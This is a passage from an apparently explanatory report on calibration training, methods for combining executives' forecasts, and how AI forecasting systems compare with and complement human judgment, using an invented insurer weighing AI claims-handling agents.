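Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that giving people feedback on their performance reduced their overconfidence but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Teaching them about the subject improved that skill but made them more overconfident. An insurer that pays for a briefing on AI agents but skips the calibration exercise may therefore end up with executives who are better informed but more overconfident.

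The Good Judgment Project is the main evidence that general training can do more than reduce confidence. Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that in the project's first two years, training improved both forecasters' calibration and their ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. One probable reason is that these forecasters had time to look things up. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when the forecaster's explanation cited a comparison with similar past events. This doesn't prove that the comparisons improved the forecasts, because forecasters may have used them mostly on questions where good comparisons were easy to find. But it suggests that an executive who looks up how similar products improved will benefit more than one who only learns to say 70% instead of 90%.

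### Missing every AI question in the same direction

Suppose the director answers ten questions about whether AI agents will reach particular levels by December 2027, and gives each event a 30% chance. The director thinks there is a 20% chance that AI improves quickly, in which case each event has a 90% chance of happening. Otherwise each has a 15% chance. The 30% forecasts are consistent with this view, because 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

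If AI does improve quickly, about nine of the ten events will happen. With nine, the director's forecasts for those events will have been too low, and the average Brier score will be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Before training, the director might have given each event a 10% chance and scored 0.73. Training would have improved the score a lot without raising any forecast above 50%.

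This result alone can't show whether the director was wrong about AI or unlucky. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives fast progress a 20% chance will look this bad one time in five. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback between forecasts, people can expect to be well calibrated only if they consider the events independent. It suggests that training people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That seems too pessimistic for executives who are often 99% sure, since the example shows that using less extreme probabilities can help a lot.

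The most important number in the example is the 20% chance of fast progress. If the director had put it at 60%, each event would have had a 60% chance. Questions about Mars and Shakespeare can't help anyone choose between 20% and 60%. The superforecasters had this problem in practice. The Behavioural Insights Team cites research in which they were almost perfectly calibrated on geopolitics over two years, but their forecasts in the 2022 tournament were too low on all four AI results.

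### From general knowledge to AI

The further a task is from the training, the less training seems to help. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's original experiments, the gains carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. The Canadian analysts practised on general knowledge and then took a test on city populations. Even on this similar material, the benefit depended on whether the question asked for a range or a true/false answer.

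Some of the benefit of calibration training carries over to real forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, ran a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of practice on general questions modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The researchers compared trained students with similar untrained ones after the fact, so hidden differences between the groups could explain some of the gain.

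Overconfidence carries over from one kind of question to another more reliably than the benefits of calibration training do. The officials Friedman studied were overconfident about facts and even more overconfident about the future, although the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. General-knowledge questions can therefore still identify overprecise executives, even if practising on such questions doesn't correct their overprecision in every domain.

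None of these experiments scored forecasts about AI, and none tested working executives as a group. The participants most like executives were officials, intelligence analysts and business students. Applying the results to an executive's two-year AI forecast therefore assumes that the caution people learn on general questions carries over to AI and to a much longer wait for the answer. Some of that caution probably does carry over, since "give wider ranges" is simple advice that applies to any subject. There is less reason to expect training to improve the middle estimate.

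### How long the gains last

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff followed up with trainees three to twelve months after training. Trained people claimed complete certainty in 10% of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people claimed it in 22% of theirs and were right on 85% of those, so some caution had apparently lasted. But only 16 of the original 24 trainees agreed to return, and one was left out of the results after misreading the instructions. Those who had enjoyed or benefited from the training may have been more willing to come back.

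The Good Judgment Project's trained forecasters were ahead of untrained ones at both the start and the end of each nine-month season. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites a study of the project by Moore and others, in which an hour of training halved overconfidence and the effect lasted into the following year. But these forecasters kept making forecasts and seeing their scores, so the results don't show what happens to an executive who takes a course in January and makes no forecasts until December. The project's four years of results also don't show that the effect of one hour of training lasts four years, because the organisers revised the course and new people joined during that time.

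The more recent studies provide little evidence about how long the effects of training last. The officials in Friedman's study answered the questions immediately after reading the briefing, and half of the Canadian analysts took their second test within a day of finishing the course.

Regular feedback probably matters more than a refresher course. The Behavioural Insights Team describes research comparing doctors with weather forecasters. When the doctors were 80% sure that a patient had pneumonia, they were right about 20% of the time, whereas it rained 80% of the time when the forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain. The forecasters often learned the outcome within hours, while the doctors waited much longer. The two jobs differ in other ways, and a doctor may have good reason to suspect pneumonia too often. Still, a two-year forecast about AI gives slower feedback than either job. The quarterly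 questions about new claims would at least keep the insurer's executives in practice.

### Whether trained people just try harder

Forecasters may improve after a course because they know the organisers expect better forecasts and so try harder. The Good Judgment Project's results offer some support for this explanation. In the first year, another 113 volunteers took a different course, which taught them to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Their scores improved by 11%, about the same as the 10% for those who learned about probabilities. If two different courses work equally well, the content may matter less than taking a course. But both courses also warned against common biases, and that shared content may explain both improvements.

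Trained forecasters don't seem to have spent more time on the task. In the fourth year, they reported averaging 3.7 hours a week, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group. Both groups made about the same number of forecasts overall. In the first year, trained forecasters returned to each question more often, and Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that this explains about a sixth of their advantage. Returning to a question more often partly reflects effort, but the course also taught forecasters to revise.

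Dropout is harder to rule out as a cause of the trained group's better scores. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had tried more than 30 questions in a year. If weaker forecasters found the course boring and quit, the trained group would have scored better even if nobody had learned anything. Friedman's experiment mostly avoids this problem because the officials read the briefing and answered the questions in one sitting, and few left the survey unfinished. It is therefore strong evidence that a short warning improves scores immediately, but it can't show whether people would remember the warning a month later.

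Whether executives improve through skill or effort matters for a company's planning, because extra effort will probably fade after the course.

### Two hours with the insurer's executives

No study has tested a two-hour session on executives' AI forecasts, so the estimates here are inferred from the evidence above. A session should make most executives give noticeably wider ranges and say 0% or 100% less often. If their 90% ranges now contain the truth 40% of the time, reaching 60% to 75% seems realistic, but reaching 90% does not. A 5% to 10% improvement in their Brier scores would be a good result on questions that resolve within a few months. The gain could be larger or smaller on AI questions one or two years ahead, because it depends mostly on whether they are right about how fast AI will progress.

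The calibration exercise needs only about half the session. Friedman's test, including individual feedback, took about 20 minutes per group, so there is time for two rounds with different questions. The second round lets people act on their first results, and the 1980 experiments suggest that further rounds add little. The trainer should give each executive their own table and tell only the overconfident ones to widen their ranges.

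The insurer should spend the other hour on AI itself, reviewing the auditor's results for older agents and the different forecasts that result from extrapolating them.

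## Combining managers' forecasts with each other and with those of AI systems

The invented insurer has forecasts from five executives and needs a single forecast for planning. The table gives each executive's quantiles as percentages of the 500 claims. For the last column, an analyst joined each executive's quantiles with straight lines and set the outer limits 15 points beyond the range, as with the operations director's forecast, but never above 100%.

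| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Chance of at least 350 claims (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of claims | 40 | 50 | 60 | 3% |
| Finance director | 45 | 55 | 70 | 10% |
| Operations director | 45 | 60 | 80 | 30% |
| Chief executive | 55 | 65 | 75 | 30% |
| Head of technology | 75 | 85 | 95 | 93% |

### Why averaging helps, and when it fails

The mean of the five middle estimates is 63%, which misses the actual result of 78% by 15 points. The executives themselves miss by 17.8 points on average. The mean does better because of an identity that holds for any set of numbers:

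squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Here that is 225 = 371 − 146. By this measure, the mean can't do worse than the executives do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. It can still do worse than the best executive, in this case the head of technology, who missed by only 7 points, but nobody knew in advance whose forecast would be closest.

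Averaging reduces ordinary error only when some estimates are too high and others too low. Here the whole reduction comes from that one person, whose estimate was the only one above 78%. Without it, the mean is 57.5%, which misses by 20.5 points, the same as the other four people's average miss.

A second formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If n people have typical errors of size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

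typical error of the mean = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters typically miss by 15 points and their errors are unrelated, averaging five forecasts reduces the typical error to 6.7 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five forecasts reduces it only to 11.6 points, and averaging fifty reduces it to 10.7. Forecasts of AI progress are an extreme case of correlated errors. Todd found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, so pooling the three groups' forecasts would also have given a forecast that was too low.

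Adding a less accurate forecaster who makes different mistakes can therefore improve a combined forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, makes this point about combining AI models. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 points. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model reduces the error to 9.7 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with the forecasts of a manager whose typical error is 14 points, but unrelated to the model's, reduces it to 8.6. However, a plain average of two forecasters whose errors are unrelated beats the better one only if the other's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large.

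### Choosing an average

The median of the five estimates is 60%, three points below the mean. It doesn't reflect how far the head of technology's estimate is from the others, which is a fault here, but it also limits the effect of typing errors. If the head of technology had typed 8.5 instead of 85, the mean would have dropped to 47.7% and the median only to 55%. The median is safer for a survey of hundreds, but with five people, someone can ask the head of technology to explain the 85%.

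The analyst can also combine the ranges in two ways. One is to average the executives' 10% quantiles, then their 50% quantiles, then their 90% quantiles. The other is to take each possible result, average the five executives' probabilities that the outcome will fall below it, and read the quantiles off the combined curve.

| | 10% quantile | 50% quantile | 90% quantile | Chance of at least 300 claims | Chance of at least 350 claims |
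|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging quantiles | 52 | 63 | 76 | 61% | 28% |
| Averaging probabilities | 44 | 62 | 87 | 53% | 33% |

Averaging the executives' quantiles gives a range about as wide as a typical executive's, regardless of how much they disagree. Averaging their probabilities gives a wider range when they disagree. Executives tend to give ranges that are much too narrow, so averaging probabilities is the better default for them, though the wider range would usually be too wide if each executive were well calibrated. In this case the two methods score about the same. The narrow range misses 78% by two points and gets an interval score of 44, while the wide one contains it and gets 43. But the choice changes the forecast chance of breaking even by eight points, so the company should settle on a method before it sees the forecasts.

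Some forecasting teams then push the average probability away from 50%, which is called extremizing. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after seeing independent evidence. The odds multiply to (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the group should be almost 99% sure. If all five read the same report, the group's forecast should stay at 70%. In *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give the fact that people hold different evidence as one reason to extremize. The other is that random errors near the ends of the scale can only go inwards, which pulls the mean towards 50%.

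The usual way to extremize a forecast is to raise its odds to a power above 1. With a power of 2, the insurer's 33% chance of 350 claims (odds of 1 to 2) becomes 20% (1 to 4). The agent handled 390, so the adjustment would have worsened the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.64. Extremizing does harm when forecasters share the same information, and the five executives all had the same trend figures from the same auditor. It suits large groups whose members have different information and whose average forecasts have a record of being too close to 50%.

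### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

An average uses people's conclusions and throws away their reasons. Structured group procedures try to share the reasons without letting the loudest person decide.

Delphi, the oldest of these methods, was developed at RAND in the 1950s. Participants separately submit estimates and reasons, an organiser returns a summary without names, and everyone revises. This continues for two or more rounds until the answers settle, and the final answer is usually the median. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it was more accurate in five, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures,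 and many of the experiments used students answering factual questions.

Delphi helps if the least informed participants revise their estimates the most. At the insurer, the summary would show four estimates between 50% and 65% and one of 85%, and the person who gave 85% would be under the most pressure to revise despite being closest to the truth. The organiser should therefore circulate participants' reasons along with their numbers.

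The IDEA protocol adds a conversation between two private rounds. At the insurer it would run like this:

1. *Investigate.* Each executive reads the question and the auditor's results for older agents, then privately answers the four-step question (lowest, highest, best guess, confidence).
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows all five answers without names and asks what could produce the highest and the lowest. The head of technology might explain that every vendor's agent improved in the last six months, and the head of claims that 100 of the files are incomplete.
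3. *Estimate.* Each executive privately gives a second answer. Nobody has to agree with anybody.
4. *Aggregate.* The analyst converts the ranges to the same confidence level and averages them with equal weights.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants working remotely in eight groups. The pooled judgments were almost always better than individuals' judgments, and discussion improved them further, partly because it revealed that participants had read the same question differently. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* cites this work as evidence that deliberation helps human experts. The protocol suits a company well because the executives need only one meeting.

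SHELF, the framework that includes the chip-stacking format, also starts with private judgments and a discussion, but ends with the experts agreeing on one distribution. They agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, even if their own beliefs still differ. The facilitator draws that curve and lets them adjust it. This gives a company one forecast with a written argument behind it. But the agreement depends on the facilitator and on who feels free to object, and SHELF has been tested against known outcomes far less than Delphi has.

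### Weighting people by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for perhaps ten to twenty quantities whose true values the analyst knows. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, and a calibrated expert's four bins should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies it by a score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

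These scores drop sharply when experts are overconfident. With 20 questions, an expert whose true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four bins gets a calibration score of 1. An expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose 90% ranges therefore contain 12 of the 20 answers, gets about 0.006. Many executives would do worse, so one member of a panel of five could easily end up with nearly all the weight.

Researchers dispute whether the weights improve forecasts, because a method that picks the best performers on some questions will look good on those same questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, held back test questions one at a time and found that the weighted forecasts beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke objected that removing one question at a time biases the test against the weights. In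 *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would be very unlikely by chance.

That result depends on a measure that multiplies calibration by narrowness. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative but less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. A company whose main problem is overprecision should probably keep equal weights and use test questions to find out who needs help setting ranges.

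### Bosses and colleagues

Suppose the insurer's chief executive opens the meeting by saying 65%, and everyone else moves their estimate halfway towards it. The estimates become 57.5%, 60%, 62.5%, 65% and 75%. Their mean goes from 63% to 64%, so the forecast is hardly better, but the gap between the highest and lowest halves. A board that sees such close agreement will trust the forecast more than it should.

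*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern among 144 students. When the students saw one another's estimates of factual quantities, their answers moved closer together and their confidence rose, but the group became no more accurate. Conversation can improve accuracy, however. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018), a live crowd of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers.

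The results may differ because people in a conversation hear each other's reasons, while the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw only numbers. Neither experiment included a boss. The insurer loses nothing by collecting estimates before the meeting, having the chief executive speak last and taking the second round privately.

Prediction markets are another way to let junior staff contradict senior ones. In a corporate prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a product ships on time, and the organisers read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. At all three, the markets were more accurate than the firm's own expert forecasts, with squared error as much as 25% lower. Prices at Google were too optimistic about the company,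 though this bias shrank as traders gained experience.

Five executives are too few for a prediction market because they would trade too little to set a price. The insurer's few hundred claims staff would be enough, and some of them know the files better than any executive. But a market on whether software will handle most claims would in effect be a public estimate of whether they will keep their jobs. An anonymous poll would collect much of the same knowledge and upset them less.

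### When executives asked ChatGPT

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives, which Çelebi (2025) details in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. A randomly chosen half then talked in small groups, while the other half consulted ChatGPT and spoke to nobody. Both groups then revised their forecasts.

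The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11 and became less accurate, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This is weak evidence, because someone who copies a figure from a chatbot also copies its decimals.

The larger problem is that every participant forecast the price of the same share on the same day. If raising the forecast hurt and lowering it helped, the price must have been below most of the forecasts. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the same revisions would have made ChatGPT look like the better adviser. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT made executives more optimistic about a rising share, but poor evidence that asking AI makes forecasts worse. The model also had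 no live market data, and nobody used both ChatGPT and a discussion, the combination Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend.

Independent research supports their suggestion that ChatGPT encouraged people to extend the trend. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend past returns too far, although individual shares tend to reverse, and that the models' forecast ranges are too narrow. With AI progress, extending the trend would have improved most people's forecasts. The habit that made executives' Nvidia forecasts worse might have improved their forecasts of the insurer's claims.

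### Experiments in which AI helped

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 online participants, who each had access to an AI assistant, to forecast the answers to six questions about five weeks ahead. The questions covered subjects such as a transport share index, migrants crossing the Mediterranean and Bitcoin's computing power. Some participants had a GPT-4 model instructed to forecast like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore past frequencies. A control group had a weaker model that refused to forecast.

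The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the bad one by 28%. The bad assistant's surprising success came mostly from the Bitcoin question, where many people seem to have confused computing power with the price. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Even bad advice can help someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions, but executives who already know that their current agent handles 40% of claims have less to gain.

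One of the six questions was about AI. Participants forecast how many AI papers researchers would post on a paper-sharing site in December 2023. When asked directly, the good assistant gave a figure that was 55% too low, but the people using it had less than half the control group's average error. That is encouraging, but the question was about the volume of research, not what AI can do. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how much a chatbot adds to unaided judgment.

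Schoenegger and colleagues also tested whether sharing an assistant would make people's errors so similar that the group's median became less accurate. They found no consistent harm. The group with the bad assistant had the most accurate medians across all six questions, but the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded.

A newer pilot suggests that the effect varies widely between users. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), teams of three discussed live prediction-market questions, and then each person made a forecast. Some teams could use one of four AI models. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

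| | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The AI models alone, on average | | 5.5 |

Learning to reason with AI like the nine people in the fourth row may not make executives more accurate. Ming sorted people into these types after the fact, and those nine also scored higher on curiosity, humility and reasoning tests, which may explain their accuracy. A fairer comparison includes all 42 AI users, who averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Another nine, who sought confirmation from the AI, did worse than a coin flip. That group is tiny, but its result is reason enough for a simple precaution. The insurer's executives should write down their own forecasts first,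 then ask the AI for its forecast without telling it theirs.

Managers did poorly against AI in a larger test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared AI models with 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs. The task was to predict which of two technology projects would raise more money, using 30 projects that were still raising funds on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best AI model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Combining human and AI forecasts didn't beat the best model.

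The best model is a demanding benchmark, because nobody knew which one it would be until the fundraising ended. The managers were also judging strangers' products, with only the information the models had. Still, the result fits the 1.7 rule above, since giving a much weaker forecaster equal weight makes the combined forecast less accurate. By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a study by Abels and Lenaerts in which groups of 2 to 16 that mixed people and models beat groups of only people or only models. The mixed groups did better because the people, though individually less accurate, were more varied.

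### How good AI forecasters were by the end of 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its public test. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information, splits each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On questions about data series, such as share prices, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in early results.

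"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a noisy test can fail to detect a real difference. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several other objections in *Not So Fast* and *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The superforecasters answered once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems now face different questions, so comparing them requires a statistical adjustment across a two-year gap. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, with about eight people per question, whereas the company's clients get forecasts from at least 16 people, who can discuss the questions and update their answers. All the questions are yes-or-no. Some systems may get their scores by copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 did when the organisers supplied them.

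The institute concedes the first point, warning that its adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, as well as questions that ask for quantiles. The copying objection is weaker for the data-series questions, because most of them have no market price to copy. The objection about teamwork still applies, and a new round of people working alone wouldn't answer it.

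More recent evidence comes from Metaculus, where AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same new questions each season. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited the professionals' large lead there to support its case, but that lead has nearly disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a company that averages every AI system it can find will do worse than one that picks a few good ones.

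AI systems have also done well in an open competition, the Metaculus Cup. In August, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and so has something to gain from this result, but thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans. Good Judgment has the opposite interest because it sells human forecasts, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using both. On short, well-defined questions, the remaining gap between AI systems and the best humans is too small to matter much to a buyer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI system can answer the same afternoon.

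Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, and that experts still thought AI was behind top superforecasters a year later. An insurer that wants to know what happens if a vendor releases a new agent by June should be more careful with an AI system's answer than with a plain forecast.

### AI systems on AI progress

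AI systems seem to underestimate AI, as people do. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published a solution in September. One surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but Alexander says the same error recurs every year.

The broadest test is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They turned 4,760 scientific advances, 1,141 of them in AI, into questions for six models. When asked when an advance would appear, every model tended to give too late a date, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Their errors were smaller for AI than for most other fields. In April 2026, the researchers also told the models that the best score on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark,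 was 79.6% and asked when it would reach 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

Part of this lateness comes from the design of the main test, which includes only advances that had already happened by March 2026. A forecast could therefore be years too late but only slightly too early. The OSWorld question doesn't have that flaw, but it is a single case.

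Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. The participants answered after many of the events had happened. They had to skip any they recognised, but some may still have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the forecasting systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 are far better, so a company can infer little from this comparison about the systems it can buy now.

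Models make a different mistake when given numbers instead of a description. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for quantiles of series that grow ever faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. At long range, the more capable models gave worse forecasts. They detected the growth and raised their 90% quantiles, which were then much too high when the growth ended. With series that grew in a straight line before breaking, more capable models did better, as usual. One model's forecast of Brazilian inflation included a note that a currency reform could end it, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

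Merrill and colleagues didn't test forecasts of AI progress, and a share of claims can't exceed 100%, which limits how far too high a forecast can be. Their results matter more for the insurer's forecasts of token use or its total AI bill. They also found that the problem didn't show up at all in scores on yes-or-no questions, so a system's rank on ForecastBench doesn't show whether its ranges are any good. The insurer should ask an AI forecaster for two ranges, one based only on the auditor's figures and one based on a written description of the question. If the first is much higher than the second, the executives could usefully discuss why.

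### What managers still add

Managers' private knowledge of the firm gives them less of an advantage once they write it down, because an AI system can then use it too. If its privacy rules allow, the insurer can give an AI system the auditor's results, the number of incomplete files and the reasons claims failed. Over several quarterly questions, it can then check whether adding the executives' estimates makes the AI's forecasts more accurate, or whether these records already contain what the executives know.

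Evidence from retail suggests that the value of adding human input to AI forecasts varies with the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which AI alone forecast best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short, while human input helped in stable settings over longer horizons. A two-year forecast about AI has a long horizon in an unstable setting, so it fits neither case.

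Choosing the question is harder to hand over to AI. In its trials, Good Judgment found that AI wrote questions with ambiguous rules, relied on data that didn't exist and missed the political context that made a question useful. The company has an interest in saying so, and AI systems could quickly get better at this. But someone would still have to tell the system that the insurer breaks even at 300 claims.

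Someone also has to decide what the forecast is for. The same paper describes a bakery where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A baker who hates running out of bread should bake more than the median forecast, and a more accurate forecast doesn't determine how much more. The insurer's executives have to choose how much they are willing to lose on software that disappoints, and they will answer to the board for that choice. This responsibility is a reason for them to understand the forecast, but not to give their own estimates extra weight in it.

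Suppose the insurer gives an AI forecaster the auditor's figures, and its middle estimate is 70%. The five executives share many of their errors. If each is typically off by 15 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their mean is typically off by 11.6 points. If the AI is typically off by about 12, its estimate should get as much weight as the mean of all five executives, which gives a forecast of 66.5%. Counting the AI as a sixth vote would give it too little weight and produce a forecast of 64.2%.

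That still misses the result by 11.5 points, compared with 15 for the executives alone. The company should start with equal weights and adjust them once several quarters of results show which side has been more accurate. It should also wait to show the executives the AI's forecast until they have given their own, because five people who have all read the same answer no longer give five independent forecasts.
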